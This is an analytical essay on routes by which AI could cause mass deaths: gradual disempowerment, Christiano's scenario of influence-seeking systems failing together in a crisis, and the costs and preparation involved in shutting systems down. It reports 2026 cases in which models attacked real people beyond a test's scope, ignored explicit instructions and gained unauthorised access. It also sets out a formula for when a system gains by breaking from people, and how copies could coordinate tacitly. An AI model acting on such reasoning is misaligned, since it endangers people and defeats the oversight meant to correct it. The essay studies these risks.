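Simon Wigley compared 167 countries from 1961 to 2011 and found that those rich in oil and gas did worse than others at reducing deaths among children under five. In 2013, Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui used data on oil reserves and discoveries and found that oil wealth was associated with lower infant mortality and longer lives. Both findings could be partly right, because oil makes a country richer, which usually improves health. Children in an oil state may be healthier than they would have been without oil, but less healthy than children in other countries with similar incomes.

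Child mortality varies widely among oil states. In Oman, an absolute monarchy, deaths before the age of five fell from more than 200 per 1,000 births around 1970 to about 10 in recent years, one of the fastest improvements anywhere. In Equatorial Guinea, one family has ruled since independence in 1968. Oil made the country one of the richest in Africa by average income, yet around 70 of every 1,000 children still die before the age of five.

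The Gulf states also complicate the second of the six claims. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they have almost no political influence. Citizens get free health care and secure jobs, even though the economy could mostly do without their labour. So being needed doesn't guarantee influence, and people who aren't needed can still do very well if the rulers regard them as their own people.

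Oil revenue therefore seems to give a government more freedom either to look after its people or to neglect them. Neglect in Equatorial Guinea has killed many children, but the population has kept growing. AI could put people at greater risk than oil does, because oil states still need human soldiers, doctors and engineers, and an oil industry doesn't keep expanding into the land where people grow their food.

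### Resistance and conflict

In all these mechanisms, a loss of influence leads to further losses. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in a related account of accumulating harms, model only this reinforcing feedback. According to Jedlička, both accounts leave out feedback that would slow the process, so the people in them seem to watch their own decline without fighting back.

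Jedlička thinks history makes that unlikely. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI use. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Laws and institutions differ between the United States, Europe and China, so AI will spread at different speeds in each, which makes a single worldwide loss of human influence less plausible.

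Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people react strongly enough to the expected arrival of advanced AI to change how it develops. If many people believed a warning about disempowerment, their reaction could then prevent that disempowerment.

A simple model shows how much the missing feedback matters. If people lose 5 per cent of their remaining influence every year, they have about 8 per cent of their original influence after 50 years. If they also win back 5 per cent of their lost influence every year, through strikes, elections and new laws, their influence settles at half its original level.

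People need influence to win any back. If the rate at which they recover lost influence falls in proportion to the influence they have left, a rate that starts at 5 per cent is no longer enough, and their influence slowly disappears. The rate would have to start at 10 per cent for their influence to settle at one half. This favours early resistance, while people's labour still gives a strike some force. Kulveit and colleagues also expect security forces equipped with AI to suppress any revolution, which would make late resistance weaker still.

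Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that some societies may end up disempowered anyway. The future could also look just like gradual disempowerment for many years before unrest broke out. Resistance is itself dangerous, because a war over who controls automated power stations and farms could kill many people who would have survived a slow loss of influence.

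### Ownership and votes

People could keep their influence by owning the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument, accepts that wages would disappear if AI did all the work, but points out that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, companies could quickly make more systems, and competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income heavily and give the money to people.

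Owners who spend some of their income would lose ground only slowly to those who reinvest nearly everything. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income and one reinvests 95 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it has shrunk by less than a third.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore predicts extreme concentration of power among a few people rather than everyone losing power. Its guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its users want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

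This is a good argument against extinction, but it does little to rule out mass deaths. Humanity as a whole would still have kept control if only a few thousand rich people survived. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of all wealth. If wages disappeared, billions of people would have almost nothing to live on except what owners or governments chose to give them.

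Voters might force the owners to share their wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI systems may distort the economy less than taxing people, because a system with no clear sense of leisure has less reason to cut back its work. Governments could give the revenue to people who had lost their jobs.

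That could work well in a democracy with large AI companies to tax. It would do much less for a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to automation, since she has no vote in the United States or China. Rich countries give about 0.3 per cent of their national income in foreign aid.

### Whether abundance would make survival cheap

Even 0.3 per cent could be a lot of money in a much larger economy. The World Bank sets the extreme poverty line at 3 dollars a day, adjusted for local prices. Giving everyone on Earth that amount would cost about 9 trillion dollars a year, or roughly 5 per cent of world output measured the same way. If output grew tenfold and the price of necessities stayed the same, the cost would fall to half a per cent of output.

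The past supports this optimism. American households spent about 17 per cent of their disposable income on food in 1960 and spend about 11 per cent now, although the world has far more people to feed. New farming methods raised the supply of food faster than demand grew.

But people can eat only so much, so their demand for food levels off as they get richer. AI companies' demand for electricity and land has no comparable limit. If that demand raised the price of necessities tenfold while output also grew tenfold, keeping everyone alive would still cost 5 per cent of output. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI increases the supply of energy and food faster than it increases its own use of energy and land. It could do either, and this might change over time.

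### Whether AI would warn people

Another defence is that AI systems loyal to their users would warn them of the danger in advance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important states, so they could coordinate fairly easily once truthful AI had warned them that they were about to lose everything. Unlike a coup, a gradual process would also give them time to respond.

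Good advice helps only people who ask for it and act on it. Venezuela's government kept strict price controls for years while economists warned that they would cause shortages. Infant mortality there was about 40 per cent higher in 2016 than in 2008, though falling oil revenue and other bad policies also contributed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself describes a future in which good advice fails as a defence. Around 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs, most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, and customers who insist on the truth are a shrinking minority.

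*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what customers prefer. The study covered 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions.

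Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might, for example, confirm a user's delusion, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Signs that the harm had happened were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they had done something that didn't fit their own values, such as sending an AI-written message they later regretted.

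When users gave feedback, they gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. The share of such conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. The ratings of potential harm are fairly rough. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

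The thumbs-up result somewhat supports the worry that a market could favour AI that tells people what they want to hear. Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study presents its findings as an early and more personal form of the same problem. But it is very far from showing how this problem could lead to deaths. It measured individuals' judgement, mostly about relationships, health and other personal matters, and did not measure whether institutions had stopped serving them. It also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the loss affects people's judgement or their ability to act on their values, so it would probably miss an engineer who had forgotten how to run a water pump by hand.

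### Wages and hunger so far

The labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, is a more direct measure of how much the economy needs people. The International Labour Organization estimates that the world's labour share fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, to a little over 52 per cent. In American businesses outside farming, it fell from about 64 per cent at the start of the century to about 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947.

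Most of this decline came before modern AI. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman traced a worldwide fall back to the early 1980s and attributed about half of it to cheaper machinery and computers. If the American share kept falling at the pace of the past 25 years, it would reach zero in about 135 years, and at the global pace it would take more than 600. These figures are not forecasts, because AI could make the share fall much faster, but they show how far the world still is from an economy without workers.

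The labour share also doesn't measure whether people can afford to live. Wages can shrink as a share of output and still buy more food each year, as in the version of the household example where the price of necessities rises by only 1 per cent a year. World life expectancy rose by several years between 2004 and 2024 while the labour share fell.

Hunger is closer to the point at which people would die. United Nations agencies estimate that 673 million people were undernourished in 2024, or 8.2 per cent of the world's population, down from 8.5 per cent in 2023. War, drought and poverty explain most of that hunger, and there is no sign that competition from AI for land or energy has added measurably to it. If AI did begin to price people out of necessities, the first sign would probably be the poorest households spending a larger share of their income on food and fuel while the world economy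 was booming.

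## How AI systems with aims of their own could fail people all at once

People could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did what its users asked. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on LessWrong, starts from a similar decline but ends with systems that pursue aims nobody meant to give them and stop serving people during a crisis. An aim here is a result that a system reliably steers towards, which implies neither consciousness nor malice. In this scenario, people have already put many AI systems to work almost everywhere. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubted the usual picture of catastrophe, in which one malicious AI surprises its makers and overpowers humanity.

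### Pursuing what people can measure

Machine learning tries many strategies and does more of whatever scores well, so it suits goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can score a system on the number of reported crimes, but it has no count of unreported ones. The system could improve its score by catching more thieves or by making crimes harder to report. Christiano gives other examples of an easily measured goal and a harder one, such as persuading someone and helping that person work out what is true.

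People can correct such failures for a while by choosing better measures. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to find and fix the failures, and that AI also works towards a measurable score. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they do get richer for a time. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

Bad measurements can already hide dangers in essential services. In 2015, officials dropped two samples from a report on lead in the water of Flint, Michigan, which brought the city's result under the federal limit. An AI system that chose where and when to test water could similarly improve the figures without making the water safer. But Christiano doesn't expect this half of his scenario to involve AI killing people on purpose, since he thinks developers can probably prevent anything so obvious.

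### Behaving well in order to gain influence

The second half of Christiano's story is about systems that steer towards influence, meaning control over things like money, institutions and armies. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a system and keeps the ones that do their job best. One version only does the job, while another steers towards influence and does the job equally well because doing so gets it deployed. Both earn the same score, so the score gives the developer no reason to reject the second.

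Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen. Many different aims could lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range of aims would match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that training would produce some influence-seeking systems by default. He thinks it is possible, but less likely, that training would produce them almost every time, even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

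AI systems with aims of their own would be hard to remove. If people give more authority to systems that seem harmless, a system's best way to gain authority is to seem harmless. Inspectors need to understand something the system does not. Once AI outthinks people, the inspectors have to be AI systems too, and they may also have aims of their own.

Some systems would fail early, such as an automated company that Christiano imagines running off with the money. But if people fix small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that might have prompted them to adopt a more thorough solution.

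### Correlated automation failure

Christiano calls it a "correlated automation failure" when many automated systems stop serving people at about the same time. He argues that society will eventually depend on automation too heavily to recover from such a failure. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave well, because they could gain more by controlling what comes after a catastrophe than by cooperating with existing institutions.

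He expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would go wrong in response to the initial shock, worsening the disruption and pushing other systems into conditions unlike those in their training, so they would fail too. Frightened people would cause further failures.

Recovery is unlikely in this story because people have lost the ability to do the work without machines, and because the institutions that would organise a response are also automated. Military leaders might give an order that is not carried out, then run into the same problem when they try to restore control. Christiano thinks a large effort to reduce dependence on fragile machines could help but might be very expensive.

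The story combines two kinds of failure. A system without any aim of its own can go wrong in strange conditions, like the AI models whose errors coincide. A system with its own aim can stop cooperating when doing so helps it achieve that aim. Either failure could cut off a city's water, but the system without an aim might work properly again once conditions returned to normal or engineers corrected it. According to Christiano, his scenario differs from an ordinary accident because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people probably can't get rid of them.

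### Whether the most influential systems would risk a catastrophe

In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police one another and make catastrophes less likely. Ngo compared them to world leaders. Society might be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but this is unlikely because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate and bind one another afterwards.

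Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested reasons why a system might take the risk anyway. It might predict that people will otherwise take back its influence. It might also expect to seize property during the catastrophe, or expect people to give it more power in the hope that it will help them.

A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Let V be the value to a system of its present position and W the value of its position after a successful break with people, and suppose that a failed break leaves it with nothing. If p is the chance of success, and the system cares only about the average result, breaking away pays when:

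p > V / W

Suppose W is 100. A system whose present position is worth 60 needs a chance of success above 60 per cent, while one whose position is worth 10 needs a chance above only 10 per cent. This illustrates Ngo's point that influence makes a system cautious. But if people are about to take away most of the first system's influence, its position might be worth only 5, and a 6 per cent chance would be enough. A crisis could also raise p, the chance of success, by making people less able to resist.

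The chance of success also depends on how many other systems break away. Ngo thought they would need to coordinate, but Wei Dai cited China's warlord era as a counterexample. In December 1915, as President Yuan Shikai prepared to become emperor, military leaders in Yunnan declared the province independent. Several other provinces followed within months. After Yuan died in June 1916, rival commanders divided much of the country among themselves without any binding agreement. Wei Dai thinks world leaders don't launch coups together because most of them, especially in rich democracies, see no way to benefit.

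Each commander could watch what the others did. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to join can change the outcome of this kind of process. Suppose one commander out of a hundred will rebel alone, another will rebel once one has, another once two have, and so on. All hundred end up rebelling. If the commander who was waiting for one rebel waits for two instead, the first rebels alone and the other 99 stay loyal. One historical case therefore shows that commanders can defect en masse without an agreement, but it is weak evidence of how likely the next mass defection is.

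Ngo replied that coordination seems difficult if each system has about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country. He agreed that AI systems would probably become able to cause such a catastrophe eventually if nobody solved the underlying problem, but was very unsure. About a year later, Ngo reread the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario. He found it too vague about what the systems would do and about whether they would need to control armies or basic infrastructure to make the failure irrecoverable.

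### Where mass killing would come in

Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the post misled readers about how violent the outcome would be. A Vox article had described Christiano's first scenario as human irrelevance rather than extinction. Shulman argued that influence-seeking systems would come to control the world's military power, possibly through armies of robots, and could then take everything people own or kill them.

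Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second half of the story, and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he expected people to lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a war. He thought a robot takeover might follow within about a year even in the milder first half. In his median forecast, people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

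Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether AI systems would need an army to take control. They might do it mostly through persuasion, and kill people only as an "afterthought", once machines could do the physical work that people do now. Until then, most of the violence might be between people.

Mass deaths could happen without either Kosoy's version or Shulman's. If the systems that stopped cooperating ran electricity and water, people would start to die during the failure, even if no system aimed to kill anyone. Extinction would still need a further cause, which the later killing could provide.

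Shulman also described a scenario in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI stays under human control. Fewer people might then die from the loss of services than in a global failure, because a country that still controlled its own AI could help its neighbours, if the AI systems that had taken over let it.

### What changes if the systems share one model

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that if most AI systems were copies of one model, they would probably either all serve people or all fail them. A system whose rivals have different aims has a reason to act early, before a rival does or its owners replace it. If all the copies share an aim, each can wait, because its replacement will probably have the same aim. People would then be less likely to get a warning from a premature attempt.

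Copies of a model might not need to communicate to coordinate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two agents trying to choose the same number from 1 to 100 without talking. If both choose at random, they match 1 per cent of the time, but if they are copies of a model that picks 42 six times out of ten, they match at least 36 per cent of the time.

Copies of an AI system would find it much harder to choose the same moment to break away than to choose the same number. A copy at a water company and a copy at a bank see different information, and neither can easily tell what the other has seen. They would need a signal that reached all the copies, such as news of a war. The crises in Christiano's story, which make society more vulnerable, could also serve as that signal.

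A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that copies would behave so uniformly, because companies give a shared model further training for particular jobs, which might change its aims. Identical systems can also come into conflict if each aims to benefit itself, as people do despite being much alike. The commenter also expected smaller deceptions to serve as warnings, such as a system tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, further training mostly directs it to a task without changing its deeper aims.

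Sharing a model also makes a bad aim easier to find and repair. Suppose 10,000 copies are in use, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing the aim in a given year. If those chances are independent, about five copies would reveal it that year, and the chance that none would is less than 1 per cent. Engineers could then correct every copy with a single update.

This advantage depends on copies revealing the aim at different times. If they all behave well until the same crisis, having many copies gives no extra warning. A repair could also fail unnoticed, because further training might remove the visible bad behaviour but leave the aim that caused it.

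### Unwanted behaviour in 2026

By 2026, developers and governments had recorded AI agents doing harmful things that nobody had asked for. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents had acted against real people outside its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The worst action was an attempted attack on a software developer who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

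The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same. Six of eight models attempted such an attack at least once, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 in none.

Models also acted against their own stated judgement. In a simulated replay of the original incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that this would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

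Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably biased towards finishing its assigned task. When asked whether the target was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the target was simulated, and they found no cases where it gave bad reasons for thinking the target was real. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that helps to complete tasks, whether or not it is sound, but they don't know enough about the training to confirm this. This looks more like the first half of Christiano's story, in which a system pursues a measurable result too hard, than like a system seeking influence for later use.

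The results provide even less evidence about a correlated automation failure. The models were attempting cybersecurity challenges with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the institute acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the original incident, according to The Record. None of the models was running a power grid or a water supply, and the study did not test whether many copies would stop cooperating at the same time. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings apply outside cybersecurity challenges. The 60 per cent figure does show that copies of one model can share a dangerous tendency without coordinating.

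Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in tests by one partner, where the models had been told they had no internet access but a mistake had connected them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other tests, and found nothing else as bad. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. In the larger search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so AI was already doing some of the inspecting that Christiano thought people would have to automate.

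### Models that recognise tests

Newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing whether they would stay within their limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better aims and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

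When a model recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence, because they may not predict what the model will do when it thinks its actions are real. Recognising the test doesn't prove that the model has a hidden aim, since a model with good aims might recognise it too. Bad results can also be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stated in 89 per cent of runs that the output from its tools was fabricated, so it might have acted differently in a real network.

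Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic (cited by Järviniemi and colleagues). If the same rate applied to a system that made a million decisions a day about pumps and switches, it would treat 7,600 of them as unreal. Nobody has shown that the rate would carry over to such work, and most of these mistakes might do no harm, but a system with no aim of its own could still cut off a town's water because it took the town for a simulation.

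Christiano's argument depends most on how systems would behave in an emergency so severe that nobody could correct them afterwards. Developers can only simulate such an emergency. In the institute's study, each of OpenAI's last three models was more likely than the one before to suspect a simulation.

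## Why switching the system off could also kill, and what makes recovery possible

If an AI system that runs essential services turns dangerous, switching it off might also kill people. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage about how this could happen. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until nobody can understand the decisions that keep society running. Turning the machines off by then "would amount to suicide", even though people never chose to give up power and the machines never seized it.

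Joy had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy condemned the murders but thought the argument had some merit and needed an answer.

Calling a shutdown "suicide" oversimplifies the choice. A worldwide loss of services could kill an enormous number of people without killing everyone, and leaving a dangerous system running could kill more.

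### The shutdown decision

Suppose a government suspects that the system running its essential services is dangerous. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right and D the number of people a dangerous system would kill if it kept running. Let r be the chance that a shutdown would prevent those deaths, and S the number of people the shutdown itself would kill. Switching off saves lives on average when:

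p × r × D > S

If D is 10 million and r is 50 per cent, the government needs to be this sure before a shutdown breaks even:

| What happens after the shutdown | Deaths it causes (S) | Probability of danger needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff take over by hand within hours | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Services stop worldwide for a week | 330,000 | 6.6 per cent |
| Services stop worldwide for four weeks, with extra deaths doubling weekly | 5 million | 100 per cent |

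The first death toll is invented, and the other two are the rough estimates from the discussion of outages above. The AI is equally dangerous in all three rows. The government should switch the system off on a faint suspicion of danger if it has a good fallback, but without one it might do better to leave the system running even if it were certain of the danger.

Waiting can make the choice harder, because S rises as people become more dependent on the system. A dangerous system may also break down eventually and cause the outage anyway. In that case, the government would do better to shut it down on a mild day, after warning hospitals. But a delay might save lives if the government could use it to train staff and build up supplies.

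A shutdown can be partial. Operators could take away the AI's control of equipment but keep using its forecasts, return to an older version, or disconnect one region at a time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, designed to reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. Governments would respond to an AI that resists by escalating from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies.

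Gruetzemacher adds that people would have to remove the threat before reconnecting anything, because otherwise it could return when power was restored. An outage might therefore last as long as it took to inspect the affected machines, which could greatly raise S.

### How people lose the ability to take over

A company can lose its manual fallback without deciding to. Suppose a water company has 100 people who can run its plants by hand and would need 40 of them in an emergency. It installs an AI controller, and each year 8 per cent of those remaining leave and are not replaced. After 11 years it has just under 40. Nothing visible happens when the number falls below 40, and the company's accounts show only the savings.

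Companies also remove old equipment. Britain's copper phone lines carry their own power, so a simple phone can work in a blackout. Phone companies plan to retire the old network by the end of January 2027, and the digital lines that replace it need electricity in the home.

Automation also lets services grow beyond what people could run by hand. Kraken managed 372,000 household devices in January 2025. If adjusting one device took a person a minute, a single round of changes would take 775 people an eight-hour day. Those households could go back to charging their cars whenever they liked with little harm. But people could not take over by hand a grid that relied on adjusting hundreds of millions of devices every few minutes.

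The people who remain get out of practice. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled and leaves them to deal with emergencies. For example, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected in 2009 after faulty airspeed readings, and the crew stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*.

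### Evidence from cockpits and hospitals

Pilots seem to keep their ability to handle an aircraft better than their ability to work out where it is and what to do next. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well by hand. But when they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error.

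The researchers also gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and disabled the warning that would have alerted them to it. All 16 said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so we can't know from this study how much skill they had lost.

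Control-room staff who lost their AI would need the same kind of thinking to work out what had failed and how to respond. That would probably be harder than turning a valve by hand.

Experience doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. A retired engineer might therefore be less useful in an emergency than a company hopes.

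Airlines may not know how much skill their pilots have kept. In a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30 per cent admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual flying, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). A separate analysis at one airline found that 25 to 30 per cent of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Many airlines discourage or forbid manual practice on passenger flights. Where airlines allow it, some pilots avoid it because they fear monitoring software will flag their mistakes.

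The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, where software points out possible growths during the examination. A Polish study published in 2025 followed 19 experienced doctors. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After the clinics introduced it, the rate was 22.4 per cent in examinations the doctors did without AI.

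*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this as a signal that needs further testing because it rests on a single before-and-after comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections that the study's patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

A larger study in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. Across all 13 doctors, the odds of finding one were somewhere between 18 per cent lower and 11 per cent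 higher after the AI period than before it.

The Polish result amounts to a 27 per cent fall in the odds, so a loss that large is unlikely to have occurred in Norway, although the two studies counted slightly different growths. But the Norwegian doctors used the AI for only about 130 examinations each on average, and carried out every examination themselves. An operator who has spent ten years watching an AI run a power grid would have had far less practice.

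Help from AI can also leave people performing worse without it, even within a single session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 168 people answered reading questions and some lost access to an AI assistant partway through. Those who lost it solved 76 per cent of the remaining questions, compared with 89 per cent for people who had never had it, and they skipped more. This may be a loss of effort rather than skill, and it could wear off quickly.

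Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that people lose complex skills they don't practise. The evidence that AI has already caused such a loss is much weaker. None of the studies tested people who run power grids or waterworks.

### The damage from drastic shutdowns

Some ways of stopping an AI would be disasters in themselves. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures against a hostile AI that has spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight it.

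The pulses could do massive damage to power supplies and cripple the computers and communications that people would need if the AI survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the pulses for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks using them could make sense only against a threat to the existence of the US government or humanity, and that even then it might do more harm than it prevented.

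Shutting down the internet would disrupt industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control. Vermeer expects that a shutdown without preparation would cause massive economic harm and significantly harm people's well-being, depending on which functions failed and for how long. People would then have to coordinate the AI's removal without the internet. The AI tools could cause less damage, but people might lose control of them too.

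Vermeer gives no death tolls and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. In the formula above, the pulses and the internet shutdown would therefore have a high S and a low r. If people knew which data centres the AI was running in, cutting the power to them would probably do much less harm.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants prioritized making infrastructure more resilient and having a response plan before the crisis began.

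### Restarting services from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a complete blackout, engineers begin a "black start" with the few stations that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel engines. They then send power from one of these stations along a line to start the next one.

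Operators then connect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand equal at each step. A block may draw more power than it did before the blackout, because its fridges and heaters all switch on at once. When several separate sections of the grid are running steadily, operators match their frequencies and join them.

Spain and Portugal restored their main grids in less than a day in 2025, with help from their neighbours. The Texas grid came within about five minutes of complete collapse during a winter storm in February 2021, and could have got very little help from other grids. More than half of the 28 generating units that Texas counted on for a black start, which means restarting the grid after a total shutdown, had problems at some point during the storm. In a worldwide failure, no country would have a working neighbour, and operators who usually relied on AI to balance supply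 and demand would have to restart their grids without it, a job they rarely do.

A restart takes much longer if equipment is damaged. Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers mostly build them to order. In 2025, American buyers typically waited more than two years for one. A country with ten spares could recover quickly from losing five transformers but not from losing 500, and the factories that make new ones need electricity too. A software failure would probably leave most transformers undamaged, because protective equipment on the grid disconnects them before they overheat.

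Repairs may also depend on the system that has failed. In July 2022 a faulty update cut off more than 12 million customers of the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers, many of them for about a day. Engineers struggled to reach the failed equipment because the network they used to manage it had gone down too. Many of them could not phone one another because their own phones relied on Rogers.

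If a grid needs AI to restart and the AI's data centre needs the grid, both could stay down in the same way. Engineers have to break this loop at only one point. They could give the data centre enough fuel to run throughout the restart, or keep a control room that can work without AI. They also need copies of the software, passwords and instructions stored where they could still get to them.

After an accident, staff may have to run a service by hand only until the AI is working again. If they switched the AI off because they no longer trust it, they must manage without it until someone has built and tested a replacement, which could take months. A fallback that can supply a city for two days might be enough after an accident but far too little after a deliberate shutdown.

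### What resilience would cost

Better preparation lowers S, which makes a shutdown easier to justify. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and suggests that good preparation might even deter an AI from trying to take control.

Switching to manual control has worked in a real attack. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the switches still worked without the computers and the distributors still had people who knew how to use them.

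Staff need frequent drills to keep such skills. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline within four to six months of training, so one exercise a year might leave people out of practice for half the year. Aviation offers a precedent. The US regulator tells airlines that their pilots must maintain manual flying skills, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*.

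Four days of drills a year would take up less than 2 per cent of an operator's working time. Keeping the operators costs far more. If each of the water company's 40 people cost 80,000 dollars a year, the company would spend 3.2 million dollars a year on a fallback it might never use. Drills on live equipment also carry some risk, because a mistake can cause an outage. Simulators avoid that risk, but a mistake that would cause problems on real equipment may have no effect in a simulator.

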